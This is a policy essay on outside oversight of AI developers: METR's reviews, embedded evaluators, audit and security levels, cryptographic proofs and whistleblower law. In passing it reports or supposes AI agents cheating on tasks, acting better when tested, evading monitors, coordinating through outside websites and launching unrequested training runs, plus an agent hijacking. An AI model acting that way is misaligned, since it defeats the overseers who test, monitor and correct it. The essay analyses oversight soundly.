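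METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can dispute the published benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR's reading of the rest, and METR concedes that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is a fair one for keeping the evidence from rivals, but it does not explain why a government shouldn't see it.

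The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show what such a reviewer can add. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about how close the estimate was to two. In the second November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed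 that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was much shorter. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July 2026. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI let them return for two more days in mid-August with a fuller set.

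The reviewers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The extra visits changed their understanding. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. METR credits OpenAI with greatly strengthening the report by sharing more data, so a reviewer limited to a fixed two-day visit would have published a weaker one.

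The investigators could not read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. According to their redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted". One noted exception was a limit of thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private report contained more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of those left out.

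In a footnote, the reviewers admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions while editing and negotiating redactions. Few reviewers would be so frank. They stand by their substantive claims, but the published wording is probably milder than the evidence would have allowed.

The investigation's narrow scope deserves more criticism than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates, from June 26 to July 13, and the terms excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore had no mandate to judge how staff had handled the warnings before the attack. The public got independent evidence about the agents' actions but had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its employees acted.

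### Embedded evaluators

These reviews each covered one company, whereas METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer with access to four companies can better tell whether a weak safeguard is specific to one company or common across the industry. But no law required the companies to take part, and evidence about internal models goes out of date within months.

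An embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, could follow such models continuously. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it. Much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test those by prompting the model. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in its conclusion because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator.

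In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently giving a team of outsiders this kind of access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI said it intended to follow.

Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by October 15, with company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic therefore keeps some control over how much of the evidence appears with the conclusions.

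Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it reason to avoid alarming them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

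In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work had begun. He also proposed a federal law with five elements, including embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the pace of development. He described Anthropic's own steps as something the company hoped "to formalize over time", so in early December the arrangement was still voluntary and Anthropic could end it.

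Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical reviews in May and November are evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from criticising the companies. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove their supervisors.

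Evaluators also have to decide what to publish. Cotra (2026) wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity after the OpenAI investigation. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove, and wants reviewers to behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside researchers could join the argument, and readers could spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Cotra concedes that the Hugging Face report fell short, since it explained the methods but omitted the prompts and code. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short because Anthropic required redactions.

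A reviewer that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 thieves stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on a developer's equipment should hold fewer secrets that could be stolen, but the developer may be able to see which files they open.

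### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to distinguish a reviewer's two-day visit from a year spent inside a company. To help with this, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

At level 1, which is close to current practice, an auditor examines one system with limited time and access, and relies heavily on what the company supplies. The auditor can conclude that the company's claims fit the evidence it shared. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, looks at the organisation as a whole and takes less on trust, so a favourable conclusion also covers how the company works. At the two higher levels, auditors would need to be able to detect deliberate deception. Level 4 would involve continuous checking, strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty, and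 would probably need technical safeguards as well as human inspectors.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic seems to be level 1, since METR could not verify some important figures and interviewed only one employee. The embedded team could reach level 2 if it gets the access Anthropic has described. The levels measure how certain an auditor can be of its conclusions. A high level doesn't mean the model is safe, since a level 4 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that N4 is dangerous.

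### Government testers and uninvited ones

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, sometimes before release. They don't depend on developers' fees, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a nonprofit can't get. In September 2025 OpenAI described what both had found in its products. The American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that took over the agent could have controlled that computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, which had access to unreleased safeguards and to models with some protections removed, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its defences against biological misuse.

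Confidential review is most useful when, as here, the company learns about flaws in time to fix them and the public hears about them afterward. But the public heard from OpenAI, which could choose what to include. Government testers sometimes publish their own findings. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so readers could see how serious the result was and where it might overstate the danger.

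Testers can also work without a company's cooperation, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's downloadable models. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A company's reputation is a poor guide to any one of its models, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

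No developer could redact these figures or choose the scenarios, and customers can compare companies directly. But uninvited testers have access only to models that are on sale or available to download. They can't test N4, see how many of its changes a human reviews, or find out whether Northfield ignored an alert. Their results are most useful as a check on system cards. These results can reveal differences that need explaining, such as when a developer reports that its model almost never cheats and an outsider finds that it cheats in half of runs.

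### The White House Accord

American developers have now promised the government they will bring in outside reviewers. President Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Its layers of oversight include internal controls, internal safety teams and outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

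The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards for the controls those auditors may have to examine. A company could pick a firm that is good at checking paperwork, then find it needs one that can test a monitoring system. Anthropic describes the pledge as a partnership with independent "auditors or evaluators", which are different jobs. An auditor might confirm that Northfield reviews a third of N4's changes, as its policy requires, while an evaluator would judge whether a third is enough.

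The accord also doesn't specify who will see the audits. If only a company's executives read them, the company may fix some problems, but outsiders will learn little more than that an audit took place. If the findings go to the government in confidence, officials will be better informed, but the public still won't know whether they acted. The six companies could publish redacted copies without waiting for Illinois to require it in 2028.

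For now, each company could publish a one-page notice with the auditor's name, who pays for the audit and how much, the questions the auditor examined, any requests for access that the company refused, and a redaction statement like METR's. Rivals would gain almost nothing from this notice. The full audit could go to the government, with the most sensitive parts available to read on site.

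## Proving a security claim without revealing the security

Security is awkward for an auditor to report on because the best evidence that a company's defences work is often a description of those defences. Suppose Northfield AI announces that its model weights are protected against theft by a well-funded criminal group. The claim matters because anyone who stole the weights of N4, Northfield's internal model, could run it without the company's monitoring or restrictions. But Northfield can't support the claim by publishing its network plans.

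### From a written rule to a current result

Northfield could offer four kinds of evidence, and each leaves something open.

| Evidence | What Northfield could show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | A rule that nobody may copy N4's weights without approval from two people | Staff may ignore the rule |
| A control that exists | Records of a device that blocks large transfers out of the data centre | It may cover only one of three exits |
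| A control that someone tested | A report by hired hackers who spent six weeks trying to remove a decoy file | They may have lacked skill, time or permission to try the easiest route |
| A result that still holds | Automatic checks since the test, and a list of what has changed | A change that looked harmless may have opened a new route |

Published safety frameworks consist mostly of policies, so readers should be careful about treating them as evidence of anything further down the table.

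A test also covers only the attacks the testers tried. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. If a researcher keeps a spare copy of N4 on a poorly defended server, a thief can steal that copy instead of the main one. Northfield should say which copies and which kinds of attack the test covered.

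Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends. A finding would then lapse automatically when any of its conditions no longer held. For Northfield, an obvious condition would be that N4 stays in the same data centre.

### RAND's five security levels

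The phrase "well-funded criminal group" is vague. RAND's five security levels give companies and governments shared terms for security claims, with each level defined by the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures RAND suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
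| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

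Northfield's claim is close to level 3. But level 3 also requires protection against employees who turn against the company, so keeping outsiders out wouldn't be enough for Northfield to claim it.

A company that says it is at level 3 could mean that it has adopted the measures on RAND's list, or that it would stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and the experts it interviewed disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for it.

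The levels also cover only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes separate levels for research secrets, which are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation.

A company can report a level without describing its defences. Northfield's statement might read like this (the details are invented):

> On October 9, 2026, the security firm Harrow Lane finished a six-week test of whether the systems that hold N4's weights meet RAND's security level 3. Its eight testers had our designs and source code, and permission to pose as employees. They did not obtain the weights, but they found eleven weaknesses, three of them serious. We have fixed nine, and one of the two still open is serious. The test did not cover our backup site. This statement expires on January 9, 2027, or sooner if we move the weights.

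An attacker would learn that Northfield has a serious weakness but not where it is, and most attackers assume that any company has one. The mention of the backup site is more useful to an attacker. Northfield could reasonably publish "the test covered most but not all copies" and give the location only to the government.

### What developers have claimed

Anthropic made a claim much like Northfield's in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include controls against weight theft. The standard was meant to stop criminal hacking groups, among others. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but anyone who assumed that ASL-3 matched RAND's level 3 would have overestimated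 the protection against employees. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 framework covers insider threats again and recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry.

xAI claimed in its 2025 framework that its security would stop a motivated attacker without a state's backing. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protections in line with RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. That is a policy, and readers can't tell from it which level Google has reached.

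Outsiders have to estimate how secure developers are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. It notes that Anthropic described some stronger controls in its February risk report, including a rule that only approved programs can run and a limit on outgoing traffic. The network enforces that limit, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for hardware enforcement. These details about which controls exist are useful, but Anthropic is their source.

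Few outsiders have checked any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. His test is good evidence about those systems, but it doesn't show whether a criminal group could access the weights.

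In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. Using a model through someone else's access is different from stealing its weights, so the incident doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim. But it shows why a security claim should specify what is protected, because most people would not expect strangers to be able to use a model whose weights were "secure".

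### Committing to a report in advance

Northfield may want to keep the full test report secret for now but let people check later that nobody has rewritten it. It can do this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from a good hash.

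1. Northfield adds a long random string to the report and computes the hash of the two together.
2. It publishes the hash, and outsiders save dated copies.
3. Months later it releases the report and the random string. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

If the hashes match, Northfield had that exact report when it published the first hash, because finding a different file with the same hash is also impractical. The report may still be false, since Northfield could have made up the whole test before publishing the hash.

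The random string prevents guessing. Suppose Northfield published a hash of only its answer to "Did the testers reach the weights?" Anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. A score from 0 to 100 would take at most 101 attempts. If Northfield adds a random 256-bit string, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible files for each answer, far too many to try.

A dishonest company could write two reports, one that the test succeeded and one that it failed, publish a hash of each, and later reveal whichever report suited it. To prevent this, Northfield should say publicly what each hash refers to, publish only one for each question, and set a date for revealing the report. Readers should treat a hash that is still unexplained after that date as a bad sign.

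Hashes would also strengthen California's rule that developers keep the originals of redacted documents. At almost no cost, a developer could include in the published version a hash of the original combined with a random string, so that an investigator could later confirm that the developer had kept the same text.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic used hash commitments on a large scale in 2026, for flaws its models had found in other people's software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explained that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing details would have helped attackers. It included hashes of documents about some of the flaws, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. It admitted in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing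 about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of cryptographic commitments, which are hashes of files describing software flaws. By November 2, the ledger listed 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a file that names the affected project, locates the flaw, describes it technically and gives the steps to reproduce it. Once the disclosure period ends, anyone can download the file and check its hash against the ledger.

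The listed contents don't include a separate random string. Guessing them still seems impractical, since an attacker would have to reproduce the description word for word, an identifier, several timestamps and the hash of the demonstration attack. Leaving out the random string would be a serious mistake if the record contained only a project's name and a severity rating, because an attacker could guess those.

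The dates are harder to verify. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that this date can be earlier than when it computed or published the hash. A hash can prove only that a finding existed by the time outsiders saw the hash, so readers have to trust Anthropic about any earlier date.

In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten flaws that were still undisclosed after the company's 90-day deadline. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so this was not necessarily a breach. Later, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone could repeat the count. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its other totals after finding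 that many reports were duplicates. The hashes can protect each finding from later editing, but they don't ensure that the totals are correct.

When Garrity did his second count, the ledger had 245 withdrawn entries. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and a date. Many withdrawals are probably innocent, since editing a file gives it a new hash and a new entry. But outsiders can't tell a corrected typo from an embarrassing false alarm. A short reason beside each withdrawn entry would help without revealing any flaw.

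### Chips that vouch for their software

While a hash commitment fixes what a company wrote, hardware attestation provides evidence of what a computer is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. A verifier then sends a new random number, so that the company can't replay an old answer, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the hash. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with that of an approved program.

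Northfield could keep N4's weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to chips that pass this check. RAND includes this approach, called confidential computing, among its level 4 measures, though it considered the technology "not production-ready" in mid-2024. The check can run every time a machine starts, so it provides more current evidence than a yearly test.

The verifier learns that a genuine chip was running the approved program at that moment, without seeing the weights. But somebody still has to examine the program, because a badly written program can pass the same check. The verifier also cannot tell whether another copy of the weights is on a machine outside the scheme.

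The verifier also has to trust the chip. In October 2025 a research attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key could forge the chip's statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a criminal group would find hard to get, but Northfield has physical access to all its own machines. Attestation is therefore more reliable for protecting weights from thieves than for proving something to a regulator who suspects the company of cheating.

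Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed larger models. Most of the delay came from moving data on and off the chip. A frontier model spread over many chips moves much more data, so the 7% figure may not apply to it.

### Proofs that hide the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. Northfield could use its private log of changes to its training code as the secret input, and a public program would calculate that an expert had reviewed 34% of the changes. A regulator could check the proof and be sure that the program produced 34% from some log, but would still have to trust that the log was genuine and complete, and that the program counted correctly.

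Google tried this in March 2026. Its researchers had designed a quantum circuit, a sequence of operations for a future quantum computer, that would greatly reduce the resources needed to break the elliptic-curve encryption protecting most cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company wanted to support its estimates without releasing the circuit, since unsupported estimates could damage confidence in the currencies. A public program ran the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used.

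Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits announced that it had forged a better result. The firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how its researcher found errors in the program that counted the resources. The forged circuit appeared to need none of the most resource-intensive operations, known as Toffoli gates, but used almost six million. Google's best circuit needed 2.1 million. The forgery passed Google's verification, and nobody could have told it from a real breakthrough by examining the proof.

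The cryptography worked as intended, and Google's scientific claims were unaffected. The errors were in ordinary code, where the programmers had left out some safety checks, presumably because every extra step adds to the computation a proof requires. Google fixed the errors after Trail of Bits found them. Before relying on such a proof, a company should publish the program and pay outsiders to attack it.

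The circuit didn't stay secret for long either. About two months later, a French researcher published one with similar resource requirements, after working out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says the team hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Gidney, who found the original improvement, now favours publishing openly, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and assures them that it has one. This idea hazard is a good reason not to use these proofs for a discovery that others could repeat, but it doesn't apply to Northfield's review log, which nobody can rediscover.

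For AI models, the most useful proof would show that a particular model gave a particular answer. The developer would commit to a hash of the weights, then prove that the model with those weights produced the published test results. This would prevent the developer from secretly running the tests on a safer model.

The main obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Without a proof, the same pass takes less than a second, so proving it was at least roughly a thousand times slower. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 short test answers would take more than ten days on one machine, and frontier models are much larger. A reviewer with access to the model could rerun the test in far less time. A proof is therefore worth the time mainly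 when the two sides can't agree on a reviewer, as might happen between rival governments.

### Where someone still has to judge

Northfield could choose hacking questions that it knew N4 would fail, then prove that N4 failed them all. It could prove that eight testers spent six weeks attacking its network, but not that they were skilled or tried hard. No chip or proof can establish that a test was well chosen, because that depends on what real attackers would do.

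These tools are also poor at proving that something hasn't happened. Northfield can't prove that nobody has already copied N4, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Northfield can honestly report only that it has found no sign of theft, and how hard it looked.

Hash commitments can help a little with the choice of tests. If Northfield published a hash of its full test plan before starting, and revealed the plan with the results, it could not quietly drop the tests it failed. An expert would still have to read the plan and decide whether a criminal group would attack that way.

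## Informing employees and hearing their concerns

Some of Northfield's employees reviewed changes to its training code, so employees don't need a cryptographic proof that experts reviewed 34% of those changes. They can spot a false claim before any regulator reads it, but only if they know what the company has claimed and what its models have been doing.

### What staff need to know

An engineer who gives N4 a six-hour job should know which version is running, which systems it can change and how it has misbehaved before. An engineer who has read about N4's two attempts to start a large training run will probably question an unexplained request for computing power rather than assume a colleague made it. The system card that Stix and colleagues propose giving staff before internal use begins could cover most of this if someone updated it after each new failure.

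Staff also need the reasons for release decisions. Suppose managers decide that N4 is safe to release because a second model monitors every session. An engineer who knows that the monitor goes offline during maintenance can object if the announcement gives that reason. If managers announce only the decision, the engineer may never realise that the gap matters. Everyone should know who can stop a test at 2 a.m. and where to go if that person refuses.

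Companies have good reasons to limit each employee's access to information, especially research secrets. But if every team sees only its own part of a project, nobody may have enough evidence to recognise a danger. Northfield's security staff might see N4 contact an outside address, while only the testing team knows that the test needed no internet access. Before the Hugging Face attack, teams at OpenAI also held separate pieces of the evidence. Poor communication may have caused this, rather than secrecy, but strict access limits make the same failure more likely.

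Northfield could reduce the problem by letting a few people read everything, including incident logs, training records and drafts of public statements. Everyone else could learn what a model did but not how the company built it. For example, Northfield could tell most engineers that N4 evaded its monitor in 7 of 400 attempts without showing them how it did so.

Directors also need information that managers haven't filtered. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI later fired him, mainly for sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning.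 This is Aschenbrenner's account, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial. If it is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for informing the board, whose job was to oversee the company's managers.

### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

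In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared didn't involve breaking the law. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risks, tolerate open criticism, and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

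OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board-led safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Neither gave employees the route they had asked for to raise concerns outside the company. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, credited OpenAI with changing its exit terms but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

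Companies' written policies have improved since then. In October 2024 Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety framework and said it would not use non-disparagement terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

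That year Anthropic proposed that every developer's safety framework describe how employees can raise concerns and how the company protects them from retaliation, but California did not adopt the idea. None of the ten framework topics listed in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) mentions whistleblowing, so although a company must have an internal channel, it doesn't have to tell the public how it works.

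### A concern at Northfield

Suppose Northfield's framework promises that experts will review at least half of all changes to its training code, and an engineer sees that they reviewed only 34% last quarter. The California statute, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The engineer can use this process if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the state's frontier AI law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

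Northfield must accept the report without a name, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't explicitly stop it from trying to identify the sender. If only nine people can see the review figures, leaving out a name offers little protection. An outside firm could receive the reports and remove identifying details, though the engineer would still have to be careful about what the report reveals.

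The law sets no deadline for the investigation and doesn't specify who should carry it out. LawAI worries that a company might choose its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or an executive who is the subject of the complaint. Northfield must update the engineer every month on the investigation and on any action it has taken. If the report is anonymous, Northfield needs something like a numbered mailbox that both sides can use.

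At least once a quarter, Northfield must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. This is the strongest part of the process because managers can't lawfully keep a complaint from the whole board. But if the engineer files a report the day after a quarterly briefing, staff and N4 could make another 3,000 changes before the directors hear about it. A serious report should go to an independent director within days.

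The engineer can go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority without waiting for any of this. The law also protects those reports, and employees can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the digest of *SB 53*, the reports are exempt from public records requests, which protects the engineer but also means the public may never hear about the problem.

If Northfield then fires the engineer, the engineer must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. Northfield must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A court can also block retaliation while the case continues. The threat of a lawsuit deters retaliation more than the state's fine does, which LawAI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

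### Who and what California leaves out

The channel is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could include everyone who works on information security or only a small catastrophic-risk team, and courts may have to decide. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Older state law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government, so an engineer outside the covered group could still report the broken promise about human review.

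But if Northfield has promised only "appropriate human review", a fall to 34% might break no law, and only a covered employee who could connect the fall to a catastrophe would have protection. Vague frameworks therefore weaken both employees' rights and the Attorney General's ability to sue.

Even covered employees may struggle to tell whether a danger counts as a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would the risk of a cyberattack directed by a person, however large. Few engineers could estimate the harm from a faulty monitor precisely enough to know whether it qualifies, so cautious ones may stay silent.

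California's law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire contractors to attack and test their models. It also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. It's unclear whether Congress is a "federal authority" under the law. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents were using other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed those incidents. An employee who knew the answers couldn't be sure that the law would protect them if they told the senator.

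### Federal and European protection

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. It would protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would set no minimum number of deaths. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Like the FRONTIER Act, both proposals will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins.

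From August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects a wide group of people, including relatives of the whistleblower whom an employer might punish at work. LawAI considers protection for relatives important around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

| | California | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
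| People | Covered employees; all employees for legal violations | AI employees; contractors too in the defence-bill version | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some relatives |
| Subjects | Catastrophic dangers; legal violations | Substantial and specific dangers; legal violations | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| Recipients | Managers, responsible colleagues, Attorney General, federal authorities | Managers, Congress, federal agencies | Employer or a competent authority |
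| Going public | No explicit protection | Not a listed route | Protected if earlier reports failed, or in an emergency |
| Company's reply | Monthly updates | None specified | Acknowledgement within 7 days, feedback within 3 months |

The federal bill has the best test for deciding which AI concerns to protect, because the worst dangers may not break any law. The European directive is better for people who have tried every official route without success, but it still requires a suspected breach of law. If the AI Act's duties don't apply to a model that only Northfield's staff use, a worried employee in Paris might have less protection than a covered colleague in California.

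### The dismissals at OpenAI

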